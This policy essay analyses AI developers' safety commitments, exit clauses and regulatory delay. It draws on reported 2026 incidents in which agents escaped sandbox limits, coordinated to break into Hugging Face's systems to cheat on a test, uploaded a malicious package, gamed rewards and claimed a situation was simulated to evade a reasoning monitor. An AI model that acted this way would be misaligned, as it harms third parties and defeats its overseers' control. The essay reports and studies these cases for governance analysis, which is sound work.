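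The July measures did not fully work. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's largest run had resumed, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then most other work with its best models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The September escape was far smaller than the July attack and OpenAI reacted sooner, so its monitoring had probably improved more than its containment.

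### Quick reactions and small harm

Developers can fairly claim to react to warnings within weeks. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic stopped its tests the day it saw the first suspicious records.

AI developers have also acted before anyone was hurt. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had started to game its rewards. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while the model's rating was still uncertain.

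But the strongest reactions came after harm that was small largely by luck. One of Anthropic's models broke into a stranger's systems and stopped by itself when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concedes that the original outcome may have been lucky. Another model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it before the registry's own security system removed it after about an hour.

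The Hugging Face attack also faded before OpenAI intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's reconstruction of the attack. OpenAI didn't intervene until 19 July. By then the agents had broad control over part of Hugging Face's systems, and the damage was limited mainly because they were only trying to cheat on a test.

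Both accounts are accurate, but the second matters more for deciding whether to wait. A developer that reacts within a day of discovering an attack can limit the damage if the attack is slow or clumsy. But if the first serious attack did its damage in two days, as the July agents could have with a different aim, a response on the eighth day would be too late.

### Twelve months and a factor of eight

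How much a delay matters depends on how far models improve during it. METR tracks this improvement with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold during a twelve-month legislative process. If models could handle 16-hour tasks when the legislature began, they could handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks, by the time it finished.

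Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, but at about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. The next table applies these rates to three delays.

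| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 days, from OpenAI's sighting of the message board to its decision to stop | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 84 days, from the Medicare breach to the government's learning of it | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months, for a law | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |

At any of these rates, AI advances little during the delays inside companies, but the same models may attack again in the meantime. Passing a law takes long enough for the models to change, even at the slowest rate. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress two days after OpenAI's admission, and it had still not passed more than 130 days later.

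Nobody can be sure that the trend still holds, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models reached that level in the spring. In March, METR also corrected a flaw that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter. This error is fairly minor, since at four months per doubling it amounts to less than six weeks of progress.

The larger disagreement is about what comes next. Amodei believes progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI increasingly helps build its successors. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, up from modest use in January. But research may not have sped up in proportion to that spending. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks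 as flat. The philosopher Toby Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027.

A longer time horizon also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous. A model might work for three weeks without trying to break into anything. But the July attack suggests some connection, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task and the harder the task was. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that kept working on tasks they couldn't solve looked for other ways to succeed. Such situations will probably become more common as developers give agents longer assignments.

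### When warnings look normal

The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had the facts but probably misjudged them because agents that cheat are a familiar nuisance. OpenAI's incident report says that every current frontier model has a problem with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic had also reported milder recklessness in its models before the breaches. It admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about its training environments as false alarms.

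The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and come to accept them.

Some people who want AI development to pause propose "retroactive if-then commitments". They ask developers to imagine what they would have promised a few years ago and to keep that promise now. In 2020, a cautious company might have agreed to stop if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. Proponents argue that developers should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They count borderline cases because they think a developer should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

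The proposal helps guard against gradual change. If each model behaves only slightly worse than the one before, there is no obvious point at which to stop. Comparing today's models with what people would have accepted in 2020 shows the total change.

Critics can reply that those older thresholds were badly drawn. "Deceives people" covers both a chatbot that invents an excuse and an agent that conceals a break-in. In 2020 few people foresaw that models would show alarming behaviour while they were still too weak to do much harm. A pause at the first instance would have come when, in Amodei's view, there was little to learn from the models. Hindsight also distorts the choice of promises, because somebody who already knows what models have done can easily invent a threshold that they have crossed. Finally, a pause that lasts until researchers agree might never end.

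These are good objections to the thresholds of 2020, but a developer could raise them against any threshold it has just crossed. A fairer check would apply a recent and specific rule to events that happened shortly before it was written. After the July attack, OpenAI began to write a list of behaviours that must be reported to senior staff. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI staff had seen both by 26 May. If the rule had been in force then, they would have had to report the problem more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

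OpenAI has carried out one such check itself. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have helped, as the events of 27 June show. The more important change is the 30-minute limit on ruling out a false alarm, because it takes the decision away from people who have grown used to strange behaviour.

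People who recognise a warning may still misread it. On 30 July Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its models had said they thought they were in a simulation, and the company largely believed them. It withdrew that interpretation in September because the models had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real. The company now sees biased reasoning and recklessness in their behaviour, both of which are forms of misalignment.

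OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree about the motive for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would remove the first motive but not the second. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months. Developers will therefore often have to choose their first measures before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

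### Models that behave differently under test

Tests are meant to reveal dangers before anyone is harmed. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that its models could behave as badly as they did in the breaches. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the most serious incident, in which its model Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the result can't show whether they would hold back on a real system.

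Other experiments make the models' statements hard to trust. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it continued until the evidence was unmistakable. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because Mythos 5 argued so persuasively that nothing was real. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably catches this behaviour.

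The opposite error is just as possible, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI built a test with tempting targets, based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. When run without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, went after the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may be, but the attack had been public for weeks and a capable model might recognise that kind of trap. The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office says OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

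A bad test result is therefore better evidence than a good one. A bad result justifies at least a temporary stop, but a model that does well on a test may still behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Records of what models have actually done help show how they behave then, and Anthropic found all four of its breaches in such records.

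## Can an early commitment be undone, and at what cost?

A bad test result can justify stopping a training run for a few weeks, partly because the developer can restart the run if the alarm proves false. Many other measures are harder to reverse. People who favor waiting fear that an early commitment will lock in the wrong measure, and that risk is more serious for some measures than for others.

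OpenAI's summer pause shows how a developer can undo a reversible measure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, prioritizing safety and alignment work. It could resume training but couldn't recover the lost weeks, and it wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A company can't take back a secret it has disclosed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that when OpenAI published its perplexity scores in November, Pachocki admitted they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Other developers will still have the figures even if they reject his common limit. Evaluators who leave a company also keep what they learned there.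 OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include cool-off periods. Such periods usually keep people from working for a competitor for a while, which delays the spread of a secret but can't prevent it permanently.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights while a government is still deciding what to do, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. A later law could stop the developer from publishing its next model but couldn't bring back the copies already downloaded. A company can more easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

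The table ranks the main measures from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is approximate because the difficulty depends largely on the terms of each commitment.

| Measure | How a party leaves | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agreements, training inspectors | It stops paying | Money and staff time |
| Access for evaluators for a fixed term | It lets the term run out | What the evaluators have learned |
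| A pause in training | It restarts the run | The lost weeks, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| A published safety framework | It publishes a weaker one | Some of its reputation |
| A statute | It persuades the legislature to change the law | The cost of complying until then |
| Security processors built into AI chips | It replaces the chips | Most of the investment |
| Publishing technical secrets | It can't | The secret |
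| For comparison: releasing a model's weights | It can't | Control over the model |

Outside access and preparation are among the easiest commitments to undo, so fear of getting stuck is a poor reason to delay them. It is a better reason to delay special chips, which have only one use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, mentions fishing fleets as a standard example of such investments. If the fishing ends, the owners can't easily use the boats for anything else.

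### Quasi-option value

Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s by asking how quickly to develop wild land. The owners of a valley can leave it wild this year and still dam it next year, but once they flood it, they can't get the same valley back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when people don't yet know how much the wild valley is worth but expect to find out, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, because the owners can still act on what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

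This benefit, called quasi-option value, is the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so owners who care only about the average result should count it too.

People who want to wait can compare an early commitment to damming a wild valley, because both are hard to undo. Their opponents can say the same of an AI catastrophe, and argue that safety measures, like leaving the dam unbuilt, prevent a permanent loss. Both comparisons can be right, so the theory can't settle the matter without numerical estimates.

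### A worked example

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a new type of model is dangerous, and everyone will find out whether it is after one period. If the danger is real and nobody is protected, the loss is 100. Safety measures cost 4 per period, or 6 in total if the developer has to rush them after a warning. Leaving a commitment costs k, and q is the probability that a warning comes in time.

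A developer that commits now pays 4 in the first period. It pays another 4 if the danger is real, and k to leave if it isn't. A developer that waits pays nothing at first. If the danger is real, it pays 6 when the warning comes in time and loses 100 when it doesn't. The expected costs are:

Committing now = 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × k

Waiting = 0.2 × (6q + 100(1 − q))

With k = 1, committing costs 5.6. Waiting costs 10.6 if the chance of a timely warning is 50% (q = 0.5), but only 3.1 if it is 90% (q = 0.9). The two choices cost the same when q is about 0.77. OpenAI took eight days to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it would be optimistic to assume that q is much higher than 0.77.

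| Cost of leaving (k) | Expected cost of committing | Committing is cheaper when q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 28.8 | Never |

With k = 30, committing early is never better than waiting, because waiting costs at most 20 even if no warning ever comes in time. At the other extreme, where the developer can leave at no cost, waiting is still better when q is above about 0.81, because the protection will almost certainly still be available later.

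The example also shows why a high quasi-option value doesn't prove that waiting is right. At q = 0.5, a developer that waited and ignored all warnings would expect to lose 20. Being able to respond to warnings reduces that expected loss by 9.4, but it is still 5 more than if the developer had committed with k = 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open from the net value of keeping it open.

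### What the example leaves out

The rows with k above 4 apply only if staying would cost even more than leaving, as it might if the commitment had no end date. If the commitment lasted only one more period, the developer would do better to stay and pay another 4. Committing would then cost 8 in total, no matter how much leaving cost, and would cost less than waiting whenever q was below about 0.64.

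The example also assumes that the measures work. If the early ones protected people only half the time, committing with k = 1 would cost 15.6, compared with 10.6 for waiting at q = 0.5. This supports the case for getting better evidence before choosing a measure. But if the rushed measures failed just as often, waiting would also cost 15.6.

Critics will also dispute the 0.2 chance of danger, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, committing is the better choice if the chance is above 0.1. Someone who puts it at 0.01 should therefore wait, while someone who puts it at 0.5 should commit even if committing were much more burdensome.

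A commitment can itself change q. Suppose outside access makes somebody more likely to notice a danger, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer that otherwise waits would then save about 3.8, which is nearly the cost of a full period of safety measures. Access can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer that wants to postpone everything else.

The example also treats all losses as falling on one party, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If only 10 of the 100 fell on the developer, it would lose 1.6 by waiting at q = 0.5, against 5.6 by committing. The developer would wait even though society would be better off if it committed, so a developer's view of when it is better to wait is a poor guide for governments. Finally, the example includes only one developer, so it leaves out how rivals respond and whether they believe the promise.

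### Sunset dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset date ends a commitment unless the parties renew it. This limits the damage from a mistake, as with the limit of 8 in the example, and makes it easier for a cautious company to agree to something new. Apollo's four-month arrangement at OpenAI works this way.

The drawback is that a developer can leave without explaining why. If Apollo's findings are embarrassing, OpenAI can let the arrangement lapse. A rule that access continues unless the developer gives public reasons for ending it would make this harder. The expiry date also matters, because a commitment that expires just before a major release will be hardest to renew when outsiders most need it.

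A scheduled review keeps the commitment in force while the parties decide whether to change it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, requires an assessment at least every 12 months. The company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. The same rules apply whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. Twelve months is a long time between assessments if models' time horizons double every four months.

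OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows what can happen when a review has no date. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company could end the halt by writing that standard itself. A review due when a model reached High would have given OpenAI more time to write it.

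### Exit clauses with a price

Trade agreements have a similar problem. A government that promises low tariffs doesn't know how badly a future slump will hurt its industries. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that an escape clause can make such an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last. The clause lets a government suspend its promise temporarily, but at a cost, such as compensating its trading partners. Without that cost, governments would use the clause all the time.

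Suppose a safety promise normally costs a developer 4 per period but occasionally costs 20. If leaving costs 2, the developer would save money by leaving even in a normal period. If leaving costs 10, it would keep the promise in normal periods and leave in the rare bad ones. If leaving costs 50, it would always stay, but it might refuse to sign in the first place.

Developers seldom face a set penalty for changing or dropping a public promise, beyond damage to their reputation. Anthropic risked that damage when it revised its policy in February 2026. A contract could set a financial penalty, such as a deposit that the developer loses if it leaves early. But a sum that hurts a small company may matter little to one with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

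Requiring a developer to give outsiders more access when it suspends a safeguard would probably work better than fining it. The developer might have to admit more evaluators and let them publish faster until it restored the safeguard. Outsiders would then see more while the risk was higher. A rich company would also find it hard to treat the added access as an ordinary expense.

### Duties that tighten but cannot loosen

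Some commitments are easier to strengthen than to weaken. A developer might be free to add safeguards at any time but need an outside body's consent to remove one. This protects against gradual weakening, in which changes that each look reasonable add up to a large one.

A duty that can only be tightened offers limited assurance if a party can easily withdraw from it. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each new national pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but a country can leave the agreement with a year's notice, and the United States has done so twice. A one-way rule can also allow only looser requirements, as in the FRONTIER Act, where officials could change the computing threshold only to exempt more models.

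One-way duties also encourage companies to promise little at first, because they can never loosen a promise later. They also preserve mistakes, since a developer couldn't drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, and it should be able to. It would be safer to apply the one-way rule to the level of protection and leave the method open, so that a developer could replace a safeguard if an evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as good.

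### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because of what another company does. The clause applies if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened before it lowers its own requirements for that type of capability. There are three further conditions:

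1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. There is a reasonable argument for the clause, at least where the danger is misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives good advice on making a weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by making its own model refuse.

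The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's escaped model is still dangerous even if another company's model has also escaped. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of a serious escape in a year. If one drops its safeguards and its chance rises to 5%, the chance of at least one escape is about 6%. If the other then relaxes its safeguards and its chance rises to 4%, the chance of at least one escape is almost 9%. OpenAI's first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

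The third condition stops two companies from undercutting each other endlessly, since each must stay more protective than the other. But the least careful developer can still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. If two companies' safeguards scored 10 and a rival's scored 2, both companies could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, and only the condition on overall risk could stop them.

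Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when the company doesn't invoke the competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce separately that this risk changed the decision, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment".

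Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. But OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's announcement of Astra's Critical rating did not invoke the clause. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such exception.

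OpenAI could keep the argument about misuse and still narrow the clause. The new version could leave safeguards against loss of control in place, require an outside evaluator to confirm the rival's conduct, and automatically restore the old safeguards after a few months unless the evaluator confirmed that conduct again.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, suggests a different kind of condition for measures that are costly and ineffective if only one company adopts them. A developer would promise to act once it had assurance that all other frontier developers would too, and explain what would count as assurance. It would not need an exit clause in case rivals refused to join, but the promise would protect nobody until they joined.

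### Cheap promises and reliable ones

The less a developer would lose by breaking a promise, the easier the promise is to make, but the less valuable it is to everyone else. The developer will keep it only as long as breaking it would lose more than keeping it. Rivals and governments can't rely on the promise beyond that point, so they may gain little from it even if the developer is sincere.

The worked example suggests a partial solution, because the developer there pays k only after everyone has learned that the danger isn't real. Lowering k in that case would not reduce anyone's protection. A commitment could therefore set a low exit penalty when independent evaluators agree that the danger is absent or the measure doesn't work, and a high one when the developer leaves because the promise has become expensive or a rival is catching up. Evaluators would often disagree or be unsure, and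 the developer would then have to stay or pay the higher penalty. A company that wanted to keep its freedom would object to this rule, but one worried only about committing to the wrong measure would have much less reason to.

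## Do commitments hold once they become expensive?

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there does best to announce that it will never pay for dams. But if people build houses anyway, the best policy is then to protect them, and people who expect this will build.

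A developer benefits from a safety promise as soon as it makes one, because careful researchers want to work there and legislators worry less. Most of the burden comes later, when a model crosses the threshold that triggers the promise and the company may have to hold back its best product. By then it has already had much of the benefit, so it has less reason to keep the promise.

Fear of losing trust gives a developer a reason to keep a promise, but how strong a reason depends on how long the developer expects to need that trust. Suppose a good reputation is worth $1 billion a year, and breaking a promise would bring in $5 billion once. A company that expects to compete for another ten years would lose $10 billion by breaking the promise, so it should keep its word. A company that expects somebody to win the race within three years would lose at most $3 billion and would gain by breaking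 it. Promises that depend on reputation are therefore likely to be weakest just before a decisive advance in AI. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reports that a safety researcher at a leading company made a similar prediction in early 2024, that voluntary governance would work for a time, until competitive pressure took over near human-level AI.

### Costs paid in advance and penalties paid later

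In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments can convince others that they mean what they say. A government can sink costs by spending money it can't recover whatever it does later, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by acting so that it will suffer if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning.

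In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give up development time for safety this autumn, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything in January. Part of the safety work also protects trade secrets, which even a company with no interest in safety would want to do.

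A published safety framework is an attempt to limit what a developer can do later. Publishing one is easy, and the penalty for breaking it is public embarrassment. That penalty is small if few people notice or if the developer can explain the change well.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. The paper treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a similar product as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. It also adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs, such as yearly audit fees, continue for as long as the promise does. Reducible costs come at the start, but the developer can recover some of them over time, as it might after investing in models that are easier to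 interpret. Instalment costs suit long promises because outsiders can see each year whether the developer is still paying.

### What sixteen companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether AI companies keep their commitments. It scores the seven original signatories of the 2023 White House pledges, the eight companies that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

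The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. For 16 companies, that made 480 answers. Two of them scored every answer independently and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Scores also varied widely between pledges.

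| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92.2% | Companies that make no such models passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 83.9% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above 66.7% |

The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9% for model weights, but this can't be right. Eleven scores are zero and the highest is 66.7%, so the average could be at most 20.8%.

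A company could score low without breaking a promise, because apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. They also have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

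A high score can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot measure what the pledges changed. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, had said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) that the companies might have taken the same steps anyway.

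The study is only weak evidence about whether companies keep expensive promises. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Protecting model weights costs much more and had the lowest score, but it is also the work companies have the most reason to keep secret. Public documents can't show whether they neglected it or did it without telling anyone.

### After Seoul

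The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that twelve companies had one by early 2026. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

A published framework may still be a poor one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study graded only what the companies had promised and did not test whether they kept those promises.

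Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only compliance with the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a risk report on time without judging whether the risk was acceptable.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3. The company promised to define ASL-4, including tests to detect when a model was approaching it, before training a model that needed ASL-3, so that it would know the next threshold before its models got close to it.

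The table shows some terms that Anthropic later loosened. It is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and its online version history.

| Earlier term | Later term | Date of change |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety tests every three months | Every six months | October 2024 |
| Tests allow for a sixfold increase in scale | An informal estimate of what more scale would do | October 2024 |
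| A model able to copy itself and survive unaided needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs further tests | October 2024 |
| The next safety level is defined in advance | No such promise | 31 March 2025 |
| ASL-3 security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | 14 May 2025 |
| No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay in two limited situations | 24 February 2026 |
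| All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | 8 July 2026 |

Several of these changes are reasonable on their own. For example, Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But it had also just missed that deadline by three days, and some of its tests had lacked the sixfold margin. The company relaxed rules it had failed to meet, although it disclosed the failures and judged that they posed minimal risk.

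The May 2025 dispute was about Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete pointed out that the company had still not fully defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds. These were general descriptions and lacked the warning tests it had promised.

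Anthropic's list of changes dates the decision to 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. The company said dangerous capabilities don't group neatly into levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. The release therefore didn't break the policy then in force. But Anthropic had dropped the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, and the main page of its version history did not highlight the change.

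Anthropic did keep the more important promise that month. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution because it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this area without something like the policy. The work needed many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made them cooperate. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's next rewrite, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account of how the policy worked inside the company is the most detailed available.

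### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to hold back a model until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels alone. RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

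According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to prepare the safeguards required by the pledge in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting use so heavily that the effect would be similar.

He also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because a positive finding could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. But a severe penalty for crossing a line can make the people who assess whether it has been crossed less honest, so such a penalty works better if someone outside the company does the assessment.

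Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and divided the rest of the policy in two. One part sets out what it will do whatever its rivals do. The other recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt them alone. The company also added regular risk reports and a list of public goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if it coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI automates the research.

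1. Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
2. All competitors at or near this level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision open. The company also decides whether a model counts as highly capable. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models roughly twice as fast as before, which is close to the definition of highly capable, so whether they qualify depends largely on how the company interprets it.

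### Was it ever a commitment?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic never bound itself to pause. The company could always revise the policy, and it had warned in the text that it might drop key terms if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He saw the purpose of such policies as pushing companies to work faster on safeguards and giving legislators something to build on, and never expected them to bring about a long voluntary pause. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

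Anthropic itself gave that impression. In May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalls that nearly every Anthropic employee he spoke to about the policy called it an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as writing that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

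*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which predates the rewrite, objected that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. Williams and Freund describe how it became easier for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. In 2023 it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

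Anthropic's commitment had an exit clause that most people overlooked, but the company dropped the commitment without invoking the clause. Anthropic says in its new policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the pledge until the company had to invoke the clause. He decided against it because he expected that doing so would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient. But they could draw the same lesson from a company that drops a promise a year or two before it applies.

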